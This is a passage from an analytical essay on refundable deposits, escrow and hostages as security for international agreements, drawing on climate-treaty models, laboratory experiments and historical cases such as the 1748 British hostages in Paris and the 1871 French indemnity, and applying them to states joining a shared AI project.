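Whatever the others do, a country gains 6 by contributing nothing, because it saves 10 and loses only 4 in benefit. Any deposit above 6 therefore makes contributing its best choice. In general, the deposit must exceed (a − b) times the agreed contribution, where a is what a unit costs the country and b is what the country gets back from that unit. This is the deterrence condition when forfeiture is certain, and each country can use known costs to calculate what it would gain by contributing nothing.

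The scheme has two stages, so that countries also have a reason to pay the deposit. In the first, each country decides whether to pay it to a neutral institution. If all pay, the rules in the table apply, and each country that contributes its full share gets its deposit back. If even one refuses, the institution returns all the deposits and the countries play the original game, which leaves everyone with 20. A country whose partners have all paid therefore gets 26 if it pays too and 20 if it refuses.

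In a second possible outcome, nobody pays because nobody expects the others to. A country that pays alone gets its money back, so it loses nothing. But if the institution keeps a small administration fee, say a tenth of each deposit, that country loses 0.7. Countries that expect the scheme to fail will then have a definite reason to stay out, and their absence will make it fail.

Countries' budgets also limit how much they can promise. A country with only 12 units could afford to contribute 10, but not to put down the required deposit of more than 6 as well. With these costs and benefits, it could promise at most 7.5. Gerber and Wichardt suggest splitting an ambitious goal into yearly steps, so that each year's deposit is returned in time to secure the next year's contribution. That suits pollution cuts, where each step is worth about as much as the last, better than an AI project.

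Gerber and Wichardt argue that their institution needs little power, since it only has to refuse demands for forfeited money and never has to collect a fine. They suggest that a body like the World Bank could serve as this institution. The institution could also require each country to prove that it had contributed, which would raise q because a country that offered no proof would lose its deposit. The same rule would be harsher in an AI project, because a government can show inspectors the data centres it has declared but can hardly prove that it has no others.

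### A fund that pays members back each year

Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler (2021), in *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, doubt that anyone would believe a rule that cancels the scheme unless every country pays. In the example, if one country refuses, the other three can still contribute 10 each and end with 22 each, instead of the 20 they would have if the scheme were cancelled. They would therefore go ahead, and the fourth country would collect 32. A country that foresees this will refuse to pay. As evidence, the three economists cite the Paris Agreement on climate change. When the United States announced that it would withdraw, almost all the other members said they would keep to the agreement.

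This objection applies less to an AI project. Countries benefit from cleaner air even if they paid nothing for it, but an AI project can withhold its models from states that have not joined. A state therefore gains less by refusing to join, and is instead tempted to leave once it has learned what it wanted from the project.

Gersbach and colleagues propose a refunding club that does not need every country to join. Members pay an initial fee into a fund, which invests the money. At the end of each year the fund pays part of it back, with larger shares going to members that have cut their emissions more. Members do not have to hit an exact target. A country that cuts a little less saves some money but loses some of its refund and suffers slightly more climate damage. The designers set the refunds so that the saving equals the combined losses at the agreed level of cuts.

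Refunds of this kind reduce how much a country can lose through the custodian's mistakes. If the custodian mismeasured a country's emissions, the country could lose its whole deposit under an all-or-nothing rule, but in the club it would lose only part of one year's refund.

Gersbach and colleagues estimated how large the fund would have to be by fitting their model to the twelve world regions of RICE-2010, William Nordhaus's model of climate and the economy. They found that the most ambitious target at which no region would rather leave limits warming to about 2.4°C, compared with about 3.1°C if each region acts alone and 1.7 to 1.8°C if all act in the common interest. The fund would need $2.64 trillion at the start.

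| Region | Highest fee it would pay to join | Present value of its refunds |
|---|---|---|
| China | $576 billion | $756 billion |
| United States | $293 billion | $367 billion |
| India | $278 billion | $221 billion |
| Africa | $223 billion | $115 billion |
| European Union | $161 billion | $156 billion |
| Japan | $88 billion | $40 billion |
| All twelve regions | $2,638 billion | $2,638 billion |

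Africa would pay almost twice what it got back, because it would also benefit from less warming. The highest fees that would keep each region in add up to exactly the size of the fund. With a more ambitious target, no division of the fees would keep every region in.

Gersbach and colleagues put the fund at 0.326 per cent of world GDP in 2015, which seems too low. Their yearly refund figures imply a world GDP of about $81 trillion, and the $2.64 trillion fund is about 3.3 per cent of that. The smaller figure makes sense only as a share of output over ten years, the length of one period in their model. The burden would therefore be about ten times what the percentage suggests, though the calculation is only an illustration. They also assume that the fund earns as much as members' money would earn elsewhere, so that s is zero. The club would be more expensive for a government that had to borrow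 its fee at a higher rate than the fund earned.

The refunds in this calculation start at about $19 billion a year, peak near $800 billion in 2075 and stop by 2115, when countries would have ended their emissions even without a treaty. Members therefore have money to lose for as long as they have a reason to cheat.

An AI project could borrow the idea by returning part of the deposit each year to members that had kept their chips and engineers in the project. This would discourage half-hearted participation, which a single deposit does not, although effort is much harder to measure than emissions. But each refund would also reduce the sum a member would lose by leaving. The project would always have to hold back enough to cover a member's current gain from leaving.

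Countries may not be able to raise such sums at once. Gersbach and colleagues consider letting them pay in instalments, each covering the next few years of refunds. This makes the first payment smaller, but every later payment gives members a new chance to refuse. Alternatively, countries could borrow their fees from the fund, so that no money would move at the start. The fund would then subtract the debt from their refunds, and some countries might end up owing it money. Those countries would have given only a promise to pay, which a deposit is meant to replace.

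### Deposits against a decisive lead

In the climate examples, a country can estimate what it would gain by cheating. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a much larger and more uncertain gain, that of a state whose AI might give it a decisive strategic advantage. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use such a lead to threaten their survival, so that they would have no reason to attack first. This promise differs from a promise to stay in a joint project, but in both cases a state makes the promise before it is strong and has to keep it afterwards.

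One remedy they consider is escrow, in which the United States would hand assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. They model this as a game between the United States and one rival, which cannot tell whether the United States is restrained or aggressive. A restrained United States gains nothing extra by dominating its rival, while an aggressive one values domination at V_D.

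In the game, the United States first posts a deposit, m. The rival sees it and decides whether to attack. War costs each side c. If the rival does not attack, the United States gets its decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. If it does, it loses the deposit, and the rival suffers a loss of V_B, which is worse for the rival than war.

Suppose that domination is worth 100 to an aggressive United States, that war costs each side 20 and that being dominated would cost the rival 200. With a deposit of 100, an aggressive United States gains nothing by exploiting its lead, because it loses as much as it wins. A restrained United States would only lose its deposit. The rival can see that neither type would break the promise, so it does not attack. With a deposit of only 60, an aggressive United States could post the money, wait until it was dominant, break its promise and come out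 40 ahead. Neither type will post less than 100, because the rival would then attack.

Patell and Guest show that both types hold back if and only if the deposit is at least V_D. This is the deterrence condition again, with q equal to 1. The rival cannot learn from the deposit which type it faces, since both types post it. In Williamson's terms, the deposit bonds the United States rather than screening it.

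The deposit works only because the United States gets it back by keeping its promise. Suppose the United States instead paid a sunk cost, one it could not recover whatever it did later, for example by burning the money in public. The payment would lower its final result by the same amount whether or not it exploited its lead, so an aggressive United States would still gain 100 by exploiting it.

A sunk cost might still be useful if only a restrained state were willing to pay it. In the example, though, a restrained United States would pay up to 20 to avoid a war that costs it 20. An aggressive one would pay up to 120, because avoiding the war also keeps its chance to win 100. An aggressive state would therefore pay any sum that a restrained state would. Patell and Guest find that this holds generally in their model. A joining fee that an AI project never returned would also fail, because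 a member that had paid it would have nothing more to lose by leaving.

Reputation is another possible security, but it too may fail when the stakes are this high. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained by it. They think the threat of losing future deals with other governments might be just as weak. A deposit avoids both problems because a depositor that breaks its promise loses the deposit even if voters approve and other governments can do nothing.

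The condition is strict because the rival in this case is sure to face an aggressive state if the deposit fails. Patell and Guest think real rivals would be less certain, because they might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one or that it would want to use it against them. If the rival in the example saw only a 5 per cent chance of domination, its expected loss from waiting would be 10, and it would not start a war that cost it 20. Modest measures could then keep its fears below the point at which it would attack.

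Partners in an AI project could also accept a deposit that would not keep every state from leaving in every case. In the earlier example, they got 2 by refusing the newcomer, 5 if it joined and stayed, and 1 if it joined and left. On average, they do better by admitting it as long as the chance of its leaving is below 75 per cent. If the loss were much larger, for example because a departing member could dominate its former partners, even a small chance of its leaving might be too much.

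### How a sufficient deposit can stop being sufficient

A deposit that meets the deterrence condition when a state signs may not meet it years later, because the state may have become so rich that it no longer minds the loss. A deposit worth 2 per cent of a country's yearly output is worth only 0.2 per cent once output has grown tenfold, and AI might bring growth on that scale. The gain from leaving may have grown at the same time. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A state that has become strong enough might also take back its deposit by force, which would lower q just when G was highest.

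Patell and Guest suggest depositing things that AI would not make more abundant, such as treasured historical objects, or increasing the deposit as the depositor's economy grows. The partners could treat a refusal to top it up as a breach, but that threat works only while losing the money already in escrow would hurt. Investing the deposit in companies that stand to profit from AI might provide part of the increase without new payments. To keep a state from seizing its deposit by force, they suggest that the custodian destroy the assets as soon as it sees the promise broken. The state would then have to attack the custodian and its victim at the same moment, which is harder than attacking the victim alone.

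The government may also change, or the same leaders may want more as power comes within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. In their model, a restrained state turns aggressive with probability p before it gains its advantage. If the rival waits, its expected loss is p times V_B, so it waits only if p is at most c/V_B. With the numbers above, this limit is 20/200, so the rival attacks if the chance that the United States will turn aggressive is more than 10 per cent.

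That calculation assumes that an aggressive government would break the promise, but in the same model a deposit of at least V_D would deter both types of government from doing so. A change of government is therefore dangerous when the partners have set the deposit too low to deter an aggressive successor, or when the successor values domination more than anyone had expected. The partners would have to set a deposit large enough to deter the most tempted government that might plausibly come to power, and today's government might find that needlessly expensive.

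The other repairs make a change of aims less likely or easier to notice. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, giving Congress more say over the use of force, and keeping up regular diplomacy, which could reveal such a change early. Members of an AI project could similarly require a parliamentary vote before any member withdrew.

A deposit also stops discouraging a state from leaving a treaty once the custodian returns it. If the money is due back after ten years, a state can wait until then, collect it and leave. Returning the money when AI reaches a certain level is no safer, since leaving may become worthwhile at that point. Patell and Guest suggest looking for an asset that can stay in escrow indefinitely while its owner goes on using it, such as AI chips in another country that the owner runs remotely. A later section examines this idea.

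Another proposal is to return the deposit a fixed and substantial time after the depositor reaches a given level of AI capability, so that the other side could use those years to negotiate or catch up. The delay would suit a joint project if the gain from leaving fell with time, as it might once outsiders had similar models and a departing member could no longer get far ahead. If the gain kept growing, the delay would only postpone the departure.

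## Laboratory experiments with hostages and refundable deposits

Experimenters have tested whether people respond to hostages and deposits as the models predict. They pay volunteers according to the outcome of a game in which each player can gain by not cooperating. To measure the effect of the security, they compare players who can post a hostage or pay a deposit first with players who cannot.

### Hostages between two people

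In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. It is a two-sided version of the Trust Game, in which only the trustee can cheat. *Hostages as a Commitment Device* (Raub and Keren, 1993) reports several experiments on hostage posting, and *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (Keren and Raub, 1993) describes others based on the prisoner's dilemma.

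Raub and Keren found support for the model's main prediction, that people will use hostages to cooperate when doing so is a subgame perfect equilibrium. They also found support for maximin, a more cautious rule by which a person chooses the plan whose worst possible result is least bad.

These two ways of reasoning can lead to different choices. Suppose two players get 5 each if both keep a promise and 2 each if both break it. If only one breaks it, he gets 8 and the other gets 1. Each can first post a hostage worth 4, which he loses if he cheats. If either declines to post, any hostage already posted is returned. Once both have posted, a player who cheats a loyal partner gets only 4 instead of 5, so each does better by keeping his promise, and each should therefore post. But a player who posts and keeps his promise gets only 1 if the other cheats anyway, out of spite or confusion. If he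 refuses to post and then cheats, he gets at least 2, so under maximin he should refuse.

If the forfeited hostage goes to the injured player, he gets 1 + 4 = 5, the same as if nobody had cheated. He can then post a hostage without risking a worse result than he would get by refusing.

According to Raub, much of the evidence from his experiments with Keren and from later ones by Snijders and Buskens indicates that trust and cooperation increase strongly when the injured player receives something of value. His simplest model does not explain this, because a trustor should not need compensation if the hostage is sure to keep the trustee from abusing trust. Real players seem to doubt that the other side will always act in its own interest, which may explain why compensation matters so much to them.

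The previous sections suggested destroying a forfeited deposit so that the partners would have no reason to drive a member out. Judging by the experiments, however, partners who would get nothing after a departure may be less willing to admit the member at all. The custodian could instead pay the partners only what they had lost and destroy the rest. In the earlier example, the newcomer's departure costs the partners 4, so the custodian would pay them 4 out of a deposit of 6 and destroy the other 2. The partners would end with 5 whether the newcomer stayed or left.

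Raub and Keren also recall older precautions, such as drinking wine from the same glass, or holding gang meetings in places so public that neither gang could escape if it attacked the other. People who do this make themselves hostages by exposing themselves to harm. Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof (2017), in *Fostering cooperation through the enhancement of own vulnerability*, let players in a prisoner's dilemma choose how much the other player's punishment could hurt them. Under one set of rules, each player chose this vulnerability unconditionally. Under the other, players could raise it in steps and make each step depend on what the other player had done.

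Subjects learned to cooperate only when one of these options was available. In a 2013 working paper with the same title, the three economists report that subjects who wanted to cooperate made themselves more vulnerable when they could do so step by step, and that this increased mutual cooperation. This favours letting members of an AI project pay their deposits in instalments, with each payment due only if the others have made theirs. The early instalments would have to be large enough to cover what a member could gain by leaving early.

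### Why deposits work better when everyone has to join

Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, ran a fairly direct test of Gerber and Wichardt's deposit scheme for public goods. Players chose whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit before anyone decided how much to contribute to a public good. If enough players joined, the agreement took effect, and members who contributed as promised got their deposits back. If too few joined, members got their deposits back at once and everyone played the game without an agreement.

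With deposits, groups achieved nearly all the available gains when the rules required every player to join, but deposits were far less effective, and in some cases harmful, when the agreement could go ahead with only some of the players.

The earlier example of four countries, each able to contribute 10 of its 20 units, shows how this can happen. Suppose the deposit is large enough to make every member contribute, outsiders contribute nothing, and nobody contributes if the agreement fails. The table gives the result for one country, depending on how many of the other three join.

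| Others who join | All four must join: country joins | All four must join: country stays out | Three are enough: country joins | Three are enough: country stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 26 | 20 | 26 | 32 |
| Two | 20 | 20 | 22 | 20 |
| One or none | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If all four countries must join, a country never loses by joining and may gain 6. If three are enough, each country does best when the other three join without it. It is better off joining only if exactly two others join, and it cannot know in advance whether they will.

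The four countries might agree on which one stays out, but each would want to be that country. If they cannot agree, and each joins with the same probability, the only equilibrium in which agreements ever form is one where that probability is one half. Each country's expected payoff is then 21.5 whether it joins or stays out. The agreement takes effect in only 5 cases out of 16, and on average the countries gain a quarter of what they would under the stricter rule.

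This example explains why deposits might do little good under partial membership, but not why they might do harm. One possible reason for harm is that people in these games often contribute something without any agreement. An agreement that only some must join gives the others an excuse to contribute nothing, and a failed attempt to form one may discourage people who would otherwise have been generous.

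McEvoy, Murphy and their colleagues (2008) studied stable coalitions, groups that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Players provided less of the public good when a stable coalition needed more members, and when many members broke their commitments. Provision rose significantly when the researchers dropped the stability conditions and required everyone to join. *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes an experiment in which players were free to stay out of an agreement, or to join and then break it. Letting players punish members who broke their commitments did not improve compliance, but letting them also punish those who stayed out raised it significantly.

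These results depend on a rule that the experimenters enforce. In Cherry and McEvoy's experiment, players could not continue with the agreement once someone refused to join, even if all the others wanted to. Governments could continue, so Gersbach and colleagues doubt that anyone would believe a threat to cancel a climate treaty. The experiment shows that such a threat works when people believe it, but it does not test whether they would believe it from governments.

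An AI project needs such a threat less because it can deny outsiders access to its models. But if the project also prevented dangerous AI development, that work would protect everyone, including governments that had paid nothing, and would face the same difficulty as a climate treaty.

### Deposits too small to deter

A deposit smaller than the gain from cheating should have no effect on a selfish player. In *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, Cherry and McEvoy (2017) tested such deposits, which players paid when they ratified an agreement. The agreement increased contributions to the public good and remained highly effective when players were uncertain how much the public good would be worth.

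Cherry and McEvoy suggest that the deposit works as a coordination device. Many people will contribute only if they expect others to, and seeing everyone pay a deposit makes them more confident that the others will contribute.

Coordination cannot be the whole explanation if all the players are selfish. Suppose the deposit in the four-country example is 4. A country that contributes nothing while the others contribute loses its deposit and ends with 32 − 4 = 28, more than the 26 it would get by contributing. Seeing the others pay the deposit tells a country little about their intentions, because a country that planned to cheat would also pay it. Expectations about the others matter only if some players would rather not cheat people who are cooperating with them.

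A small deposit may also work by adding to a player's reluctance to cheat. In the example, it reduces the reward for cheating from 6 to 2. A player who would sacrifice up to 3 units to avoid cheating would cheat without the deposit but contribute with it. The deposit can therefore deter this player even though it would not deter a selfish one, and the other players have good reason to expect this.

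An experimenter could separate the two explanations by varying the size of small deposits. A deposit of 1 should work nearly as well as a deposit of 4 if deposits help mainly by coordinating expectations, but much less well if they help mainly by reducing the reward for cheating.

There is some evidence that the money matters. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, describe a 2016 experiment by Dannenberg in which an agreement took effect only if every player joined, but joining cost nothing and bound nobody. The agreement did not increase contributions. Since it also gave players a chance to coordinate, something about paying a deposit must have made the difference, unless this experiment differed from the deposit experiment in some other way that mattered. Players may find a payment more convincing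 than a signature, even when the sum is small.

Small penalties have not worked consistently. Del Ponte and colleagues compare three experiments in which groups voted on whether to introduce an automatic penalty for members who did not contribute in full. When the penalty was too low to deter a selfish player, Tyran and Feld (2006) and Vollan and colleagues (2017) found no significant effect, while Gallier (2020) found a significant increase in contributions. Tyran and Feld found an increase when the penalty was high enough to deter such a player.

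Raub suggests that people may want to repay a hostage with trust, or to act consistently with having posted one, which is another reason small deposits could help. In *Commitments and reciprocity in trust situations*, Vieth (2009) ran two laboratory experiments with pairs of strangers to separate the effect of earlier decisions from the effect of what each player stood to gain. People's earlier behaviour influenced later decisions and also changed how much the outcomes mattered to them. It is less clear how this would apply to a government, since the ministers who decide to leave an agreement may not be the ones who paid the deposit.

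Even if the coordination explanation is right, deposits that work this way would address only one reason a state might leave an AI project. Some members might want to stay if they expect the others to, but fear that another member will leave first and take the project's knowledge with it. A small deposit from every member could ease that fear. But a member that expects to gain a decisive strategic advantage by leaving would want to leave even if it were sure that everyone else would stay.

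### Penalties that participants can avoid

In the deposit experiments, the experimenters decided what members had to contribute. Del Ponte and colleagues tested what happens when players can write their own obligations, as governments would. They recruited 371 participants from the National University of Singapore's subject pool to play online in groups of three for 18 rounds. In each round, everyone chose how much to produce, up to 40 units. Each unit earned 12 points but raised the risk of a disaster, which would wipe out a participant's earnings for that round. The risk, in per cent, was the square of the group's total production divided by 100, so 50 units meant a 25 per cent risk and 100 units made a disaster certain.

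If all three participants think only of their own earnings, each produces 25.8 units and the risk is 60 per cent. They would earn the most as a group by producing 19.2 units each, which would lower the risk to 33 per cent.

The first three rounds had no agreement. In some groups, participants then made pledges for each block of three rounds. Each participant proposed a limit on their own production, the group voted on the pledges, and each participant decided whether to join. In some of these groups, members also paid a penalty of 8 points for every unit they produced above their pledge, and the members shared the penalties equally.

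The economists set the penalty high enough to hold everyone at 19.2 units if all three joined and pledged to produce no more than that. At that point, a participant who produces one more unit earns about 5.3 points but loses the same amount to the penalty, because he is fined 8 points and gets a third of it back as a member. Sharing a penalty among all the members therefore weakens it. To avoid this, a custodian dividing a forfeited deposit among the members of an AI project would have to leave out the member that forfeited it.

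Some groups, with or without pledges, also graded each other after every round. The participant with the most points at the end had a tree planted in his name in Indonesia. The table gives average results from the fourth round on.

| Treatment | Units produced per participant | Participants who joined | Pledges below the participant's earlier production | Choices within the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
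| No agreement | 23.5 | – | – | – |
| Grading only | 23.2 | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and penalties | 24.0 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges and grading | 23.5 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges, penalties and grading | 23.6 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

None of the agreements reduced production. Most participants joined and kept their pledges, but the pledges required little of them. Members kept their pledges more often with penalties, though somewhat fewer participants joined. With penalties alone, the average pledge allowed 26.3 units, more than participants produced in groups without an agreement, so the penalty applied to production that few wanted anyway. Del Ponte and colleagues had predicted this from game theory, since a participant who expects to pay a penalty can refuse to join or can make a loose pledge.

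Participants gave lower grades to those who produced more, but the low grades did not make anyone produce less either. A tree is a small prize, so this is weak evidence about how much governments care about their reputations.

Participants could not set the size of the penalty, but they could decide whether it would ever apply. In Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, players chose how much they could lose, and many chose enough to support cooperation. Each of those players needed only one other to cooperate and could respond to that player's choices. In a group of three, the other two might take advantage of a participant who held back.

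Governments in an AI project could undermine a deposit in the same way, by agreeing to a large sum and then defining leaving so narrowly that nobody would lose it. A treaty might, for example, let members train large models at home for national security. A member could then build a rival programme under that exception and keep its deposit. The partners would therefore have to bargain as hard over the list of forbidden acts as over the size of the deposit.

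Refunds can also weaken an agreement if they are too easy to claim. Jacobson and Spraggon (2025), in *No Refund, No Problem*, studied a public-good game in which contributors could sometimes get their own contributions back. Optional refunds worked relatively poorly when players chose them afterwards, and when a refund was possible, players who were more willing to take risks reduced their contributions relative to cautious players. The game refunded the contribution itself, whereas a deposit is returned only after the member has contributed, but the result still gives some reason not to let a member of an AI project withdraw its deposit whenever it likes.

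### From volunteers to governments

Experimenters make unusually good custodians. In the deposit experiments, a member that broke the agreement lost its deposit automatically, so q in the deterrence condition was 1. Experimenters also know who contributed, so loyal members run no risk of wrongful forfeiture. The experiments therefore test whether people respond to security that works, whereas treaty partners have often failed to enforce forfeiture, as a later section describes. Kopányi-Peuker and colleagues come closer to the situation of governments because the other player has to inflict the punishment, but that player has no trade or alliance with the offender to protect.

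The sums were also small. Participants in Singapore earned an average of 10.70 Singapore dollars, about 8 US dollars, for half an hour's play, or less than 50 US cents a round. Someone may willingly give up a few cents to be fair to strangers, so a small deposit may be enough to keep him loyal. It is much less likely to keep a government that expects to gain billions of dollars by leaving. The results on deposits too small to deter are therefore the riskiest to apply to an AI project. The finding that people avoid penalties by making weak promises probably applies better to governments, because larger stakes would give them more reason to do so.

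No player in these experiments could become strong enough to ignore the rules. In the Singapore game, nobody could earn more than 480 points from production in a round, and participants could work this out beforehand. An experimenter could come closer to the case of AI by letting one player's reward for cheating grow tenfold at an unpredictable moment while the deposit stayed the same, or by letting a player who had grown rich enough take the deposit back. The models already predict that this player would cheat, so it would be more useful to learn whether the others would see this coming and refuse to admit him or ask for a larger deposit, or would trust him because he had kept his word in the early rounds.

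Finally, volunteers decide quickly and on their own behalf. The participants in Singapore took an average of 7.2 seconds to choose how much to produce. A government would take months, with advice from lawyers and intelligence agencies, and might have to persuade a parliament. That could make it more cautious about breaking an agreement, but also better at finding ways around one. Volunteers also go home with less money if they forfeit a deposit, unlike ministers who forfeit their country's. An experiment could test how much this matters by having one player decide whether to break the agreement and another bear the loss.

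## The historical record: people, territory and revenues given as security

Rulers in earlier centuries sometimes gave security whose loss would hurt them personally, unlike a deposit of public money. In 1526 Francis I of France, a prisoner of the Emperor Charles V, signed the Treaty of Madrid to win his release and sent his two eldest sons to Spain in his place. Once home, he refused to carry out the treaty, which would have cost him Burgundy. Charles held the boys for about four years, until Francis paid a large ransom.

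Charles was unlikely to kill the princes, so Francis was risking a few years of their liberty and, as it turned out, a ransom. He evidently thought Burgundy was worth more. Charles had little use for the boys except to trade them, so the forfeiture became a negotiation. Partners holding the deposit of a state that had left an AI project might be tempted to settle in the same way.

### Hostages

Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist, set out the customary rules in his treatise on the law of nations (1758), treating hostages as one kind of pledge. A state could hand over people of rank, a town, a province, or valuables such as the jewels Poland once pledged to the rulers of Prussia. The holder had to return them once the other side had done what it promised, and could not keep a hostage to secure a new claim. If the other side broke its word, the holder could imprison the hostage for life but could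 not kill him. Vattel thought that rulers who had killed hostages had wrongly assumed that a sovereign may stake his subjects' lives.

Vattel recognised that property, unlike a hostage, compensates the injured side. He thought a hostage secured an agreement only because a decent ruler would hate to abandon an innocent person.

The threat was harsher in medieval Europe, at least in principle. According to Kosto's *Hostages in the Middle Ages* (2012), the guarantee rested on the danger to the hostage's life if the agreement failed. In practice, rulers often broke such agreements, and holders rarely executed the hostages. Some holders did kill, starve or mutilate them, but King Stephen's refusal to kill John Marshal's son seems to have been more typical. The people who gave hostages probably knew that the risk of execution was low.

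Hostages had other uses besides guaranteeing treaties, which may be why the practice lasted so long. Kosto regards them as a political institution rather than a simple pledge. In the early Middle Ages, they were part of warfare and diplomacy, alongside kinship and alliance. Later they also represented communities and secured ransoms and debts. Princesses at foreign courts had similarly mixed roles. An American Economic Association account of research on royal families lists them as possible hostages, representatives or spies. A young nobleman who grew up at another ruler's court might make friends there, which could make peace more likely after he returned home, even if nobody had ever meant to harm him.

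Kosto also devotes a chapter to conditional hostages, who went into custody only if the agreement failed. They resembled a performance bond more than a deposit. The giver handed over no one at the start, but the holder had to trust that the hostages would appear if called.

Chroniclers mention hostages constantly, but scholars paid them little attention before Kosto's book, according to Bachrach's review of a later collection of essays on the subject. The judgement that hostages were rarely executed therefore rests on fairly recent work. Estimating how often hostages prevented a breach would be harder than estimating how often they were executed.

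Either side could cheat over the hostages. In 1513 a Swiss army besieging Dijon took hostages and went home after the French commander, La Trémoille, promised it 600,000 crowns and the surrender of the French claim to Milan. Louis XII refused to ratify the agreement. The Swiss had little to hold over him, because La Trémoille had promised four of Dijon's leading citizens but sent men of the lowest rank, whom the French would not miss. Williamson's king, by contrast, wanted a hostage whom the holder would not value.

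Rulers who held hostages also broke their agreements. In 1353 Zurich gave hostages to Duke Albert of Austria while arbitrators settled a dispute between them. The city accepted the ruling although it thought it unjust, but Albert then made new demands and kept the hostages. Christian II of Denmark, stuck off Stockholm with a starving fleet, proposed peace and asked for hostages so that he could come ashore safely. The Swedes sent seven noblemen, and he sailed away with them as soon as the wind changed. No third party held the hostages in either case, so the side with most to gain from keeping them decided whether to return them.

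### Two British peers in Paris, 1748–49

European governments still exchanged hostages in the mid-eighteenth century. The Treaty of Aix-la-Chapelle ended the War of the Austrian Succession in October 1748, and both sides agreed to return most of what they had captured. France would give up Madras in India and its conquests in the Low Countries, and Britain would give up Louisbourg, a fortress on Cape Breton Island off the coast of Canada and one of its few major successes in the war.

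The website America's Best History reproduces the clause about hostages, which explains why they were needed. France could leave the Low Countries soon after ratification, but because of the distance nobody could say when the British would leave Cape Breton. France would therefore withdraw first, so Britain had to send two people of rank to France as hostages until reliable news arrived that Britain had returned the island and its other conquests.

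The British public was furious, mainly because France sent nobody in return. Britain could have used the same argument to ask for French hostages, since Madras was farther away than Cape Breton. An etching from that December, Wellcome Collection's *The Earl of Sussex and Lord Cathcart stand within an embattled enclosure*, shows the two hostages in something like a prison while an onlooker asks where the hostages for Fort St George, the British fort at Madras, are.

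France wanted noblemen, but ministers also worried that sending a member of the House of Lords might infringe the privileges of Parliament (Eagles, 2018, *'Persons of Rank and Distinction'*). The government found two peers who did not sit there. Lord Cathcart was a Scottish peer whom his fellow peers had not yet elected to represent them, and the Earl of Sussex was still under age. A newspaper correspondent who signed himself "A Briton" suggested that the most suitable hostages would be the negotiators who had accepted the condition. He meant it as an insult, but under his proposal the people responsible for the promise would have borne the loss.

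The two hostages, Cathcart and Sussex, had a pleasant time. They had given only their word of honour not to leave, dined privately with Louis XV and asked London for more money to pay for their entertaining. Their one serious difficulty was Charles Edward Stuart, the Young Pretender, whose family claimed the British throne and who often attended the same parties. At the end of August 1749 France declared itself satisfied that the British had left Cape Breton. Cathcart and Sussex chose to stay longer and reached London at the end of October.

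Britain kept its promise to return Louisbourg, but the hostages can hardly explain why. The comfortable exile of two noblemen was a trivial loss compared with a fortress. Britain also wanted Madras back, and if it had kept Louisbourg, France could have resumed a war that had gone well for it in the Low Countries. Perhaps the hostages mattered more to French ministers, who could point to them when asked why they were giving up territory first. The hostages secured only the handover. Most people on both sides regarded the peace as temporary, and Britain and France were at war again in the following decade.

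### Occupied territory

A province is a far more valuable pledge than a nobleman, so a creditor is more tempted to keep it. Under Vattel's rules, a state that held a town or province as security could not treat it as its own and had to return it in the same condition. He thought it very unwise to pledge territory this way, because ambitious rulers would find a thousand pretexts for not returning it. A creditor could also take ownership openly. The dukes of Savoy mortgaged the Vaud, now part of Switzerland, to Bern and Fribourg, which went to war and kept it when the dukes did not pay.

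After defeating France in the Franco-Prussian War, Germany held French territory as a pledge for an indemnity of 5 billion francs, and later returned it. The timetable for withdrawing German troops depended on the payments. *Transfer Problem Dynamics* (Devereux and Smith, 2005) translates the terms from the Treaty of Frankfurt. France had to pay half a billion within thirty days of regaining control of Paris, a billion more by the end of 1871, and another half billion by May 1872. The remaining 3 billion fell due in March 1874, at 5 per cent interest, which would stop on any part paid early. France had to pay in gold, silver, bills of exchange or the notes of a few foreign central banks, so it could not settle the debt by printing its own money.

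| Year | Paid to Germany | Share of that year's French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 1.4 billion francs | 7.2% |
| 1872 | 1.8 billion francs | 8.7% |
| 1873 | 2.3 billion francs | 11.1% |

Devereux and Smith put the whole transfer at 22 per cent of a year's GDP, but the yearly estimates they use add up to 27 per cent, so about a quarter is a fair round figure. The transfer was also roughly two and a half times the French government's annual budget.

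France raised most of the money through two bond issues, in 1871 and 1872. Investors applied for far more bonds than were on offer, which Taussig, in *International trade*, says "astonished Europe". Many of the buyers were foreigners, and French investors sold foreign assets. This shifted much of the burden from the years of payment to later taxpayers. According to Revue Politique, the last payment reached Germany in September 1873, about six months ahead of schedule, and France regained its territory.

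The early payment is the best evidence that the pledge worked. France was borrowing by selling 5 per cent bonds below their face value, so it paid its lenders more than the 5 per cent Germany charged, and paying Germany early saved no interest. It did save the cost of keeping the German garrison, which France paid on top of the indemnity, but the main benefit was that the troops left sooner. Adolphe Thiers, the president, had committed himself to paying early, which was part of the reason Bismarck, the German chancellor, was content to deal with him.

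Bismarck may have found it easier to return the pledged territory because Germany had already annexed what it wanted, Alsace and part of Lorraine, with about 4 per cent of the French population. The occupied districts farther west were worth holding mainly for the money they would bring in.

The territory was the security in this arrangement. The 5 billion francs were the payment France had promised, which it never got back. This distinction matters for an AI project because the episode shows how much a government will raise to recover something its voters badly want, but is little evidence of how much a government would volunteer to put in escrow. Modern budgets and parliaments raise further questions, which a later section covers.

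After the First World War the victors used occupation again, but to secure a much longer list of promises. Under the Treaty of Versailles, Allied troops would hold the German lands west of the Rhine, with bridgeheads on the other bank, for fifteen years as a guarantee that Germany would carry out the treaty. They would withdraw in stages after five, ten and fifteen years if Germany complied, and could return if it refused to pay reparations. Germany could end the occupation sooner by meeting all its obligations, but these included disarmament and a reparations bill that would take decades to pay. A single payment therefore did less to bring the troops' departure closer than it had for France in 1872.

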